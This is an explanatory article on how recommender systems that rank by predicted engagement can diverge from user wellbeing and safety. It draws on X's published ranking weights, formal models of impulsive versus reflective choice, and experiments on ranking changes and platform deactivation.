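# Engagement metrics and user wellbeing: how recommender systems that optimise for clicks can work against the safety of their users

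## What do recommender systems optimise, and why do they use clicks?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting how that user will respond to them. Recommender systems fill social media feeds, choose the next video or song, pick news stories and products, and place advertisements. Unlike search engines, they don't need the user to enter a query. Most of them rank items by predicted engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments, shares and return visits. Platforms use this behaviour to estimate what people value. People often do engage with what they value, but they can also engage with items they don't. This matters most for people in distress, who may linger over material that harms them.

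*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), by Stray, Halevy and colleagues from universities, civil society groups and companies including Meta, Google and Spotify, defines engagement as behaviour that arises in the ordinary use of a platform and is "thought to correlate with value" to the user, the platform or someone else. Designers use these signals as substitutes for value because they expect them to indicate it, but that expectation can be wrong.

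### How a feed is built

Most commercial systems share a rough design, which Stray and colleagues describe in simplified form. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast and deliberately loose filter narrows the remaining items, possibly billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model then predicts how the user would respond to each candidate. A formula combines the predictions for each candidate into one score, and the system sorts the candidates by score. Many systems then adjust this order in a step called re-ranking, for instance to break up a run of items on the same topic.

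X, formerly Twitter, gives an unusually detailed view of these steps. In August 2026 it published the code for its main feed together with the parameters that weight each signal, according to a TechCrunch report that Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reproduced. A blogger who traced the code in *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. For each candidate the model makes about sixty predictions. It estimates the chance that the user will like the post, reply, copy the link, follow the author, or mute, block or report, and it also estimates quantities such as the number of seconds the user will spend looking. The score is a weighted sum:

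score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability that this user takes a particular action on this post, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. Predicted seconds are added to the sum in the same way, with a weight per second. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, lists the main positive weights as of August: about 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like.

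Suppose the system is comparing two posts for a user who follows both accounts. Post A is a photograph from a museum, and Post B is a provocative remark from a newspaper columnist. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights come from X.

| Predicted action | Weight | Probability, post A | Probability, post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

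Post A scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.17. Post B scores 0.02 + 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.26, so the columnist's post ranks first, although the user is five times as likely to like the photograph. If the company cuts the weight on replies from 5 to 1, post A falls to 0.13 and post B to 0.10, and the photograph moves to the top. The order flips when the weight crosses 2. The model's predictions about the user are the same in both cases, and only the value the company places on a reply changes.

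*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that X's ranking formula multiplies each weight by the estimated chance that the viewer will take that action. Reports are very rare, so the chance of one is tiny and needs a large weight, −234 in X's code, to affect the ranking at all. A weight therefore reflects how common an action is as well as how much the company cares about it. Many people instead divided 234 by 0.5, the weight of a like, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. This is a mistake because the formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received.

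X then adjusts the summed score. It multiplies the score of a second post by the same author by 62.5 per cent and that of a third by 43.75 per cent, and it cuts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by a quarter. The weights also change between releases of the code. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick found that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December, while the weight on a like rose to 0.708.

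Publishing the code provides only limited transparency. Several commenters on Slashdot objected that nobody outside X can check that the live system runs the published code. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argues that two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. If that is right, even a faithful copy of the code would leave out most of what matters, because the patterns in people's behaviour are in the data.

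### Why behaviour replaced ratings

The first recommender systems asked people to rate items. GroupLens, which filtered posts on the discussion network Usenet in the mid-1990s, let readers rate each post with a single keystroke and predicted a reader's ratings from those of similar readers. Netflix did much the same with star ratings. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of the non-profit's 2020 workshop with researchers, product managers and journalists, explains that it was hard to get people to rate every post they read or film they watched, so designers turned to things people did anyway, such as clicking a headline or buying a product. By the mid-2000s, Google News was choosing stories based on a user's click history.

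Behaviour has practical advantages over every other source of feedback. Stray and colleagues say it supplies many orders of magnitude more data than surveys or paid raters. It arrives as soon as the user acts, and it costs almost nothing extra to collect, because using the product generates it. Surveys reach a very small fraction of users, and people who receive too many stop answering. Some platforms rank partly by predicted survey answers, but they have to extrapolate those predictions from few responses. Workshop participants who ran recommender systems said that only one or two per cent of their users ever adjusted a control, so settings also provide little feedback.

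Services also have a commercial reason to use clicks. A service with no engagement has no users, whether advertising, subscriptions or a public broadcaster's budget pays for it; the BBC's recommendations also rely on engagement. But clicks do not turn directly into revenue. A subscription service depends on people renewing, and a platform funded by advertising often uses one system to choose the content and another, with a different objective, to choose the advertisements.

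Companies also use engagement metrics to decide which product changes to keep. Engineers usually test a change to a ranking formula on stored data first, and then in an A/B test, which randomly gives users one of two versions and compares a metric between the groups. If the result is good, the company extends the change to more users and keeps monitoring its effects. Random assignment makes this a strong method, because a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the change itself. However, the method is only as good as the metric. Suppose a change shows people fewer upsetting posts and lowers time spent by one per cent. The results will automatically include the fall in time spent, but they will show any benefit to users only if somebody has built a way to measure it.

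Stray and colleagues, several of whom work on recommender systems, describe staff negotiating over whether a gain in one metric justifies a drop in another. Teams also set "guardrails", which are numerical limits on how far a later change may worsen a protected metric. A guardrail can protect anything the company measures, including the prevalence of harmful content. In practice, engagement has an advantage because companies already measure it for every user and in every test.

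### Clickbait and Goodhart's law

A proxy metric is a quantity that people measure and optimise in place of one that is harder to measure. Most metrics are proxies, and a proxy can work well for years as long as nobody optimises it too hard. Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people use it as a target. For example, school test scores may track learning reasonably well until schools use them to decide which pupils advance. Teachers then begin to teach to the test, and scores can rise without a matching rise in learning.

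Two processes make engagement a less reliable proxy for an item's worth. The ranking step searches a huge pool for the items with the highest predicted engagement, so it tends to pick those whose engagement most exceeds their worth. The people who make the items also notice what gets shown and produce more of it.

Clickbait was the first widely recognised result of optimising for clicks. Partnership on AI writes that it "lives entirely in the difference between user value and user clicks". Early news recommenders in effect treated a story as valuable if the user clicked its headline. But users also click headlines that promise more than the article delivers, and clicks do not measure their disappointment afterwards.

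Platforms responded by changing the proxy. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes how Yahoo, Facebook and others adopted dwell time, the time a user spends on a page before returning to the list of recommendations. Readers misled by a headline tend to leave quickly. Facebook also compared clicks with shares, reasoning that a post many people open but few share might be clickbait. These rules helped but missed a lot of clickbait, and most large platforms moved on to classifiers, models that learn to recognise clickbait from hand-labelled examples.

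Dwell time also has faults. If older people read more slowly, a system that relies on dwell time will overestimate how satisfied they are. The length of a visit also depends on whether the item was the first one the person clicked in the list, which has little to do with its quality. Making time the target is a larger worry. *What are you optimizing for?* warns that moving from clicks to time spent in the app may reduce clickbait, which is fairly visible, but increase addiction, which is harder to quantify.

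X's current formula gives little weight to clicks or viewing time. By Mick's reading, a click had a weight of 0.274 in December 2026, less than half that of a like, and each predicted second of viewing added 0.004 in the August code. Replies and shares count for far more, and people can game them in the same way. In November X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description of the reply label, predicted replies no longer count towards such a post's ranking. Mick could not confirm that the penalty was active, because the final switch is missing from the public code. Either way, X has had to build a second measure to protect its engagement measures from gaming, much as Facebook did with clickbait a decade earlier.

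### Wellbeing and safety

Wellbeing, or how well a person's life goes for them, is one candidate for what engagement should be a proxy for. It is hard to define, and *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being* (Docherty and Biega, 2022) sorts the many definitions into three accounts, each with its own way of measuring wellbeing.

On the hedonistic account, wellbeing is feeling good. Psychologists measure it by asking people how often they feel happy, sad or angry, and how far they agree with statements such as "I am satisfied with my life". The eudaimonic account, which goes back to ancient Greek philosophy, equates wellbeing with flourishing, which means developing and using one's capacities. There is much less agreement on how to measure this, and one review that Docherty and Biega cite found 45 versions of the idea and 63 different measures. The structural account concerns the conditions a person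 lives in, such as income, housing, pollution and access to health care, and how class, race, gender and disability shape them.

The choice of wellbeing measure affects what a study can find. An evening of funny videos may lift someone's mood and do nothing for their flourishing, while an argument with a friend that ends in better understanding could do the reverse. Research on social media has relied heavily on hedonistic measures, largely because they require only a short questionnaire. Docherty and Biega object that this research, and the industry's talk of "time well spent", treats wellbeing as a matter of individual self-control and overlooks causes that no user can change. They are right that a feed is only one influence among many, which is a reason to expect its average effect to be modest. A large randomised experiment can still measure that effect, because it spreads differences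 in income and housing roughly evenly across its groups.

Safety is distinct from wellbeing. Stray and colleagues list it as its own value and use the term broadly, to cover bullying, dehumanising attacks and disturbing content. For people in crisis, the relevant sense is the narrower one of protection from serious harm, such as suicide, self-injury or a worsening eating disorder. Wellbeing comes in degrees, and researchers usually report it as an average, which can hide serious harm because so few people suffer it. Suppose a change to a feed raises the mood of 999 users by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale and lowers one user's mood by 50 points. The average still rises by about 0.05 points, so the change would pass an A/B test on mood.

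Platforms have mostly handled safety through moderation, which removes prohibited items before ranking. This works for material that is dangerous to nearly everyone, but does much less about items that are harmless to most people and harmful to some. A dieting video, for example, breaks no rule, but a person with an eating disorder may be especially likely to watch it to the end. Stray and colleagues ask, without answering, whether a platform that can infer the disorder would be permitted, or even obliged, to override that person's expressed wish to see such videos. A platform that ranks only by predicted engagement chooses by default not to override it, because its formula ranks the video higher the more likely the person is to watch.

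## Why can a system that predicts clicks accurately still serve its users badly?

A recommender system can predict clicks perfectly and still put the worse item first, because the chance of a click is different from its value to the user. Suppose users click item A in 10 per cent of showings, and each click leaves them 2 units better off on some scale of what matters to them. They click item B in 20 per cent of showings, and each click leaves them 1 unit worse off. A system that ranks by clicks puts B first, even though over 1,000 showings of each item, A's 100 clicks produce a gain of 200 units and B's 200 clicks produce a loss of 200 units.

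More data would not change that choice, because the predictions are already right. Changing the weight on clicks would not change it either, because any positive weight multiplies both scores by the same factor and leaves B ahead. To rank A first, the system would have to multiply each click probability by the value of the click, which gives 0.2 units per showing for A and −0.2 for B. Platforms record clicks but seldom have data on their value. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) calls this kind of mismatch "functional" because the system works as its designers intended but optimises signals that diverge from what people value.

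Some clicks leave people worse off because clickbait misleads them about what they will get. Other clicks are harder to explain because people know what they are getting and would rather stop, yet keep choosing it. Most engagement ranking relies on revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want, and this behaviour conflicts with it.

### The impulsive self and the reflective self

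*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a formal model of this conflict, starting with the example of a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who has nearly emptied the bowl may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of reach. A host who assumes the guest wants more chips may make matters worse, although the same assumption would be safe if the bowl held salad.

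In the model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self, which the authors call system 1, reacts to the item in front of it. The reflective self, system 2, looks ahead and weighs the feed against other uses of the time. The user scrolls through items one by one, and four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self still wants more.
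- W is the value of whatever the person would otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulsive self. The authors call this "moreishness".

When an item triggers the impulsive self, the user continues to the next item regardless of what the reflective self wants. Otherwise, the user continues only if the reflective self wants more.

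A session therefore has two stages. In the first, the reflective self is still getting something out of the feed. This stage lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second, the reflective self has finished but cannot leave until an item fails to trigger the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W, the value of the time. Adding the stages gives:

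expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It anticipates the second stage and stays away if the expected utility is negative.

In this example, v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, so the user wants ten items and gains half a unit from each. The table shows what happens as the platform makes the feed more moreish and changes nothing else.

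| Moreishness (p) | Expected session length, in items | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness (the pull to keep consuming) varies, sessions grow longer as the user's utility falls, and are longest when the visit has become worthless. Past that point the user quits "cold turkey". The company would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse, with no warning in the session data.

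Better content can produce the same session length. If p stays at zero and q rises to 14/15, the user wants 15 items, views 15 and gains 7.5 units. A log would record the same 15-item session for this user as for the one in the table who gained nothing.

Moreishness can benefit users, because gripping material is often more enjoyable. Suppose an item's value, v, rises with its moreishness, p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. Utility then rises from 5 units to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, where sessions last 11 items. A platform that maximises session length would raise p to about 0.9, where sessions last nearly 19 items and utility has fallen to zero.

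The paper also proves that, in this model, the most engaging content can differ from the most useful for only two reasons. Either the engaging content is more moreish, or it holds the reflective self's interest for longer but gives less value per item. For example, a cook who never acts on impulse and needs to learn one technique might get it from four short videos, each worth 2 units after subtracting the time it takes, for a total of 8. A drawn-out series of ten videos, each worth half a unit on the same measure, gets more engagement but gives a total of only 5.

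Engagement is a good proxy for value to users when no content strongly makes people want more and all of it has roughly equal value. The second condition is stricter than it sounds, because small differences in value per item add up over a long session. Determining whether a real feed meets these conditions requires data beyond session lengths.

### Why better incentives would not be enough

Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform that wants only to make its users happy. They deliberately leave out a common explanation for unsatisfying feeds, which is that companies earn more when people stay longer. The platform can observe how long sessions last but not how much users benefit from them, so it treats longer sessions as a sign of happier users and chooses the feed that makes people want to keep scrolling. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a well-meaning outsider who wrote a browser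 plug-in to re-rank the feed would face the same problem. If they are right, a ban on advertising would remove one reason to ignore users' interests, but it would still be hard to know what those interests are.

Incentives still matter, because they affect whether a company pays to find out what its users value and whether it acts on the answer when doing so would reduce engagement. Under the model, a company can find out fairly cheaply, since even sparse surveys can show what sort of content its platform has. If reported satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. Break reminders can also help, because they should shorten sessions sharply when moreishness is high but barely at all when it is low.

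Users can also supply some of the missing information by refusing items they would rather not see. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how much effort this takes. In this version, the reflective self chooses whether to open an item, and the impulsive self determines how long the person stays. Suppose a tempting video holds someone for 20 minutes and a more rewarding one for 5. An algorithm that maximises viewing time will keep offering the tempting video unless the user refuses it more than three times in four. With each refusal, the user gives up the modest enjoyment the video would have given and benefits later, when the feed improves.

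Shirali proves that training a feed benefits only users who plan far enough ahead. The rest end up watching what serves the algorithm's objective. Users need much less foresight if they can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click on a button that does nothing else for them. Without such a signal, training a feed is hard for anyone, and a person in a crisis is unlikely to be thinking about how today's clicks will shape next week's recommendations.

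### Popular and niche tastes

Engagement can be a poor measure of value even when every user chooses sensibly. A click shows that the user preferred an item to the alternatives, but not how strongly. A system that counts clicks will therefore undervalue items that a few people love.

Suppose a platform shows two items per visit, and the visitor either clicks one or does something else. A popular item gives every user 1 unit of value. A niche item gives 10 units to one user in 20 and nothing to the rest. The platform doesn't yet know who the niche fans are. If it shows two popular items, users click in 80 per cent of visits. If it shows one of each, the fans click in 98 per cent of visits, but the other users, who now see only one item they value, click in 75 per cent.

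| What the platform shows | Visits with a click | Average value per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Two popular items to everyone | 80% | 0.80 |
| One popular and one niche item to everyone | 76% | 1.20 |
| The mix to niche fans, two popular items to the rest | 81% | 1.25 |

A system that maximises clicks on the next visit picks the first row. It never shows the fans a niche item, so it never identifies them. A utility-aware policy starts with the mix, identifies the fans from their clicks and moves to the third row. It loses about four percentage points of engagement for a few visits and gains about one point on every later visit, so over a long enough period it improves both measures. Average value rises by more than half but engagement barely improves, so a company that tracks only engagement has little reason to try this policy.

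This kind of exploration can work on a real platform. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a temporary campaign changed what users saw. Their responses gave the recommender evidence that its usual ranking had not produced, and the resulting policy matched content to users better and raised engagement. The paper leaves open how this affected users' welfare. It also warns that forced exploration can increase engagement even when the campaign was meant to improve wellbeing. A system that explores and then judges the results by clicks will find content that people struggle to stop using as well as content they love.

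### Temptation and the alternatives to the feed

Kleinberg and colleagues model how long people stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model which item they pick. Each item has an enrichment, meaning its real value to that user, and a temptation, meaning its immediate pull. The user also has an outside option, which is whatever they could do instead of using the platform, and picks the option with the highest choice score:

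choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the user's choices depend on enrichment. Under the model's assumptions, people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose one, because rating takes more thought.

The paper contrasts a student who should be revising for an exam with someone who might otherwise gamble online. The scores below are invented, and λ is 0.25.

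| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revising (off the platform) | 8 | 2 | 3.50 |
| Gambling (off the platform) | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Lecture video | 6 | 2 | 3.00 |
| Popular science show | 4 | 6 | 5.50 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 8 | 6.25 |

A click ranker shows cat videos to both the student and the gambler, and each gets 1 unit. Ranking by enrichment puts the lecture first for both. The student ignores it and keeps revising, which is worth 8 units, but the gambler ignores it and gambles. The science show would give the gambler 4 units but would draw the student away from revision. The best recommendation therefore depends on what the person would otherwise do, and sometimes it is one they will turn down.

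Recommending worthy items is not enough, as one of the authors found after ordering *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix's DVD service and returning it four months later, unwatched. Anwar and colleagues instead score each item by the enrichment the user should end up with:

expected enrichment = (chance the user picks the item × its enrichment) + (chance the user doesn't × average enrichment of the outside options)

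Choosing the highest-scoring item in each round provably gives the best total over many rounds, provided the platform knows everything except which outside option the user has at that moment.

The model also implies that an extra recommendation can do unlimited damage if it is tempting enough to be chosen and bad enough once chosen. If people always chose what was best for them, it could not hurt, because they could ignore it. Kleinberg and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. If each thumbnail on a page has a 20 per cent chance of triggering the user's impulsive self, a page with five thumbnails has a 67 per cent chance.

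In simulations with 1,000 artificial users and 250 items, the method beat rankings based on clicks, ratings, pure enrichment and pure temptation. Ranking by clicks beat ranking by ratings when the options outside the platform were tempting but poor, because it kept people on the platform. The method also won on MovieLens, a public set of 32 million film ratings, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the data contain no clicks, so the authors simulated them. They also assumed that temptation does not affect ratings, and measured success using their own estimated model. The result shows that the method works if people behave as the model assumes. The authors think it suits YouTube and Netflix better than social feeds, where seeing a post and consuming it are almost the same act.

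### What engagement logs reveal about addiction

Both models depend on facts that a platform doesn't normally observe, such as what the user gave up to be there. To examine whether a serious problem would still show in the logs, Docherty and Biega took the eight criteria of an internet addiction questionnaire, adapted from one for gambling, and asked what pattern each would leave in a platform's engagement data.

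They expected only two of the eight criteria to leave a visible pattern. A person who needs more and more time online to feel satisfied should have lengthening sessions with flat or falling satisfaction, although satisfaction would have to be measured separately because a log doesn't record it. A person who repeatedly fails to cut down may have long gaps followed by bursts of heavy use. A diagnosis requires five criteria, so a platform that detected both patterns perfectly would still be three short.

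Most of the other criteria concern life away from the screen. They include preoccupation with the internet, irritability when cutting down, lying to family about use, risking a job or relationship, and going online to escape problems or low mood. The remaining criterion, staying online longer than intended, happens on the platform, but the platform rarely has a record of what the person intended. The visible patterns are also ambiguous, because someone travelling with a poor connection will produce gaps and bursts of activity too.

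Docherty and Biega reasoned about what the logs should contain and did not analyse real ones, so a statistical model might find traces they did not anticipate. Researchers also disagree about whether internet addiction is a clinical disorder. The exercise still shows that time spent is a poor measure of what a clinician would ask about. Reducing use may not be a cure either. Docherty and Biega cite gaming research that found that people under stress and with low self-esteem sometimes play heavily to escape, and cutting their playing time would leave the stress in place.

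### When does retention bring engagement and value together?

A natural response is to optimise for whether people come back instead of what they do in a session. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the impulsive self controls much of the session, but the reflective self decides whether to begin one. A return visit is therefore better evidence of value than a long visit. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Meta's research laboratory, builds on this idea by inferring what users value from whether they return. In the model in *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), interest declines with extended use and poor recommendations eventually drive people away, so a company that wants years of engagement may do best by suggesting a pause.

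Retention helps only if three conditions hold. First, the reflective self must decide to return, but notifications, habits and links from friends can bring people back without a considered decision. Second, users must be able to predict how a visit will go. Third, their alternatives must be good enough that they would leave a poor service. In the table of moreishness above, raising p from 0 to 0.75 lowers the highest value of W at which anyone still visits from 1.5 to about 1.15. The people with the best alternatives leave first, while those who are isolated or have little else to do stay and look like satisfied customers.

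People may also stay on a platform because they would be worse off if they alone left. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that used real incentives to measure how college students value TikTok and Instagram. The standard measure of consumer benefit, which takes other people's use as given, was positive. When the researchers included the platforms' harm to people who don't use them, the total was negative. Some active users would prefer that the platform did not exist, so even perfect retention would not prove that it makes them better off.

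Retention is also difficult to optimise in practice, because the data are sparse and noisy and it is hard to tell which recommendation brought someone back. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), which describes work at Pinterest, accepts that optimising immediate engagement alone could hurt long-term value. Its system learns instead from what users do soon after a recommendation, including whether they follow one pin to the next, and it raised retention in A/B tests. But users could follow a trail of pins out of lasting interest or because each pin makes them want another. A company that treats retention as a measure of value, and predicts it from such behaviour, is relying on two proxies.

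### Who decides that a choice was a mistake?

The idea of temptation assumes that some choices are mistakes, and a critic may ask who is entitled to say so. A nurse who watches reality television after a night shift may be resting as she wishes. If she later tells a survey that she should have read a novel, her answer may reflect guilt or social expectation more than her real preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, which is a value judgement that their mathematics doesn't establish.

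Anwar and colleagues reply that their system imposes no outside moral standard. They argue that any recommender has to serve one self or the other, so choosing between them isn't really paternalistic. They propose asking users at the start whether they want a system built around enrichment or engagement, and predict that users would always choose enrichment because the reflective self would be choosing. They are right that engagement ranking is not neutral, but their prediction is close to circular, since asking in a calm moment determines which self answers. A setting that people can change at any time would be a better safeguard, because it would let the nurse overrule her earlier resolution.

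Docherty and Biega note that one person may search for a yoga studio and another for a bar, and that nobody can rank these choices for wellbeing without a view of what a good life is for each person. To form such a view, a platform would need far more intimate data than clicks, and collecting that data would give it power over its users.

Paternalism is a weaker objection to the other arguments. Readers who click a misleading headline would themselves say that it let them down. The cook with ten videos and the niche fan who never sees a niche item aren't making a mistake, and a better ranking would give them more of what they already want.

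The two-self model is harder to apply to a person in crisis. Someone who deliberately searches for material that facilitates self-harm may be acting on a settled intention, and a recommender that served the reflective self would then help them carry it out. Search engines such as Google and Bing already add suicide-prevention results to searches about suicide. This is justified because it may prevent serious harm, whether or not the search was impulsive.

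## Does engagement-based ranking measurably make people worse off?

Experiments on Twitter found that engagement-based ranking picks angrier posts than a chronological feed does, and that people feel angrier after reading them. But a six-month trial that changed the ranking on three platforms found no effect on people's general wellbeing. People who quit Facebook for several weeks do feel slightly better on average.

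In a ranking experiment, people stay on the platform but see different posts, so researchers can isolate the effect of the ranking. In a deactivation experiment, people stop using the platform altogether. If they feel better, the ranking may not be the reason, because they also lose their friends' news, the advertisements and the notifications, and they spend the time on something else.

### How Twitter's users reacted to its ranking

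In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the top ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and reported what emotions each tweet's author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Everyone rated both sets, so differences between people cannot explain the results.

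The researchers report effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely answers vary, with 0.2 commonly considered a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the chronological ones (0.47), and readers felt angrier after reading them (0.27). Readers also felt more anxious (0.12), sadder (0.09) and happier (0.12). The algorithm strengthened all four emotions, whereas Milli and her co-authors had predicted that it would make people happier and less angry, because platforms tend to keep the rankings that bring users back.

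The effect was stronger for political tweets. Those the algorithm chose made readers angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.37 standard deviations, and readers wanted to see them less, by 0.18. Across all tweets, people preferred the algorithm's selection by only 0.06 standard deviations, even though Twitter's own A/B tests had found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the site.

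The researchers also built a third feed by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the same set of about 20. This feed made readers happier and less angry, sad and anxious than Twitter's ranking did. Some of that improvement comes from the method, because the same people rated the same tweets for both preference and emotion, and people may prefer tweets that please them. The feed also contained less political hostility than Twitter's ranking, but almost entirely because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both.

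The study recorded reactions to single tweets moments after participants read them, and did not track whether the anger lasted. A person can be angry about a report of corruption but glad to have read it, and be in a good mood a few hours later. The study may also understate the ranking's full influence, because the algorithm affects chronological feeds too. People follow accounts that it has shown them, and authors learn to write what it rewards.

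### Replacing the ranking for weeks or months

During the 2020 US election, Meta and outside academics ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, Guess and colleagues replaced users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. According to Milli and colleagues, the experiment measured attitudes between two weeks and three months after the change and found no significant effect on affective polarisation (how much people dislike supporters of the other party). *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists related experiments that limited reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements. None changed polarisation either.

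Meta paid for this research, but the outside academics took no money from the company, as Michael Wagner, who observed the project, explained in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. According to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), neither the company nor its researchers could restrict the findings. The null results are therefore worth taking seriously, but they concern political attitudes. They give reason to doubt that brief reactions to hostile posts turn into lasting dislike, but don't show whether a chronological feed improves anyone's mood.

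Two later experiments on X also focused on politics. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) switched users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds and found mixed effects on engagement and political opinions, but none on affective polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) kept the algorithmic feed but ranked hostile political posts lower for ten days, which reduced polarisation by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. A ranking that targets a particular kind of post can therefore have an effect that sorting by date does not, so a chronological feed is a poor stand-in for all the alternatives.

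The Prosocial Ranking Challenge measured wellbeing directly in a test of five alternative ranking algorithms on 9,386 people between September 2024 and February 2025. The organisers chose three of the algorithms from a competition and added two of their own. A browser extension rearranged participants' feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit, while a control group kept each platform's usual ranking. For wellbeing, participants rated how often in the past two weeks they had felt, for example, "calm and relaxed" or "cheerful and in good spirits". Separate questions covered their experiences on the platforms, including whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful or seen something that affected them badly.

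The table gives each algorithm's effect in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean that people were worse off than under the usual ranking.

| Algorithm | Change to the feed | Wellbeing | Experiences on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same and moves down insults and outrage | 0.003 | −0.016 |
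| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of each party | 0.013 | −0.064 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | −0.013 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Adds posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.016 | −0.068 |
| All five combined | | −0.003 | −0.038 |

None of the wellbeing effects is distinguishable from zero. The combined estimate has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.03, so a large average benefit or harm from these changes is unlikely. The algorithms reduced polarisation slightly, by 0.027 standard deviations. Daily use rose by about 19 seconds on X and fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit.

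Participants reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly because of two algorithms, Challenging Stereotypes and Add News. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that news can be upsetting and that posts which contradict people's assumptions can be unpleasant. Both algorithms also inserted posts from accounts users had not chosen to follow. So even a well-intentioned alternative to engagement ranking can make a feed worse for the people reading it.

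The trial was a weak test of whether ranking affects wellbeing. Four of the algorithms aimed to reduce polarisation and the fifth to inform people, and none aimed to improve mood. The extension worked only on desktop computers, where participants spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms. It also did not move photographs and videos without captions, which could be an important source of unfavourable comparisons with other people. The researchers asked people in the feed whether reading the platform that day had made them angry, sad or disgusted. They found no significant effect, but few people answered, so it remains unclear whether the anger that Milli's team measured carries over into ordinary use.

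### What happens when people leave

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) asked 2,844 Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to deactivate and checked that they had. Deactivation improved wellbeing, especially for users who had started out feeling worse.

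Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27 per cent of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only. Both groups deactivated at first, so everyone saw themselves as part of a study about quitting. After the election, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

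Quitting Facebook improved a combined index of these answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and quitting Instagram improved it by 0.041. People rated their happiness on a five-step scale from "never" to "all of the time", and quitting Facebook raised the average by 0.053 of a step. That is about the same as five people in every hundred going from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often" while the other 95 stayed the same. On the combined index, a person in the middle of the group would overtake about 2 per cent of the others.

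Marginal Revolution's *Is this a lot or a little?* (2025) asks whether the effect is large or small. Few individuals would notice a change of this size. It is a little over a fifth of the average benefit of psychological interventions such as mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy, which a review of 419 trials put at 0.27 standard deviations. But across 100 million users, the same shift would be equivalent to about five million people feeling happy more often, which is a large effect for one product.

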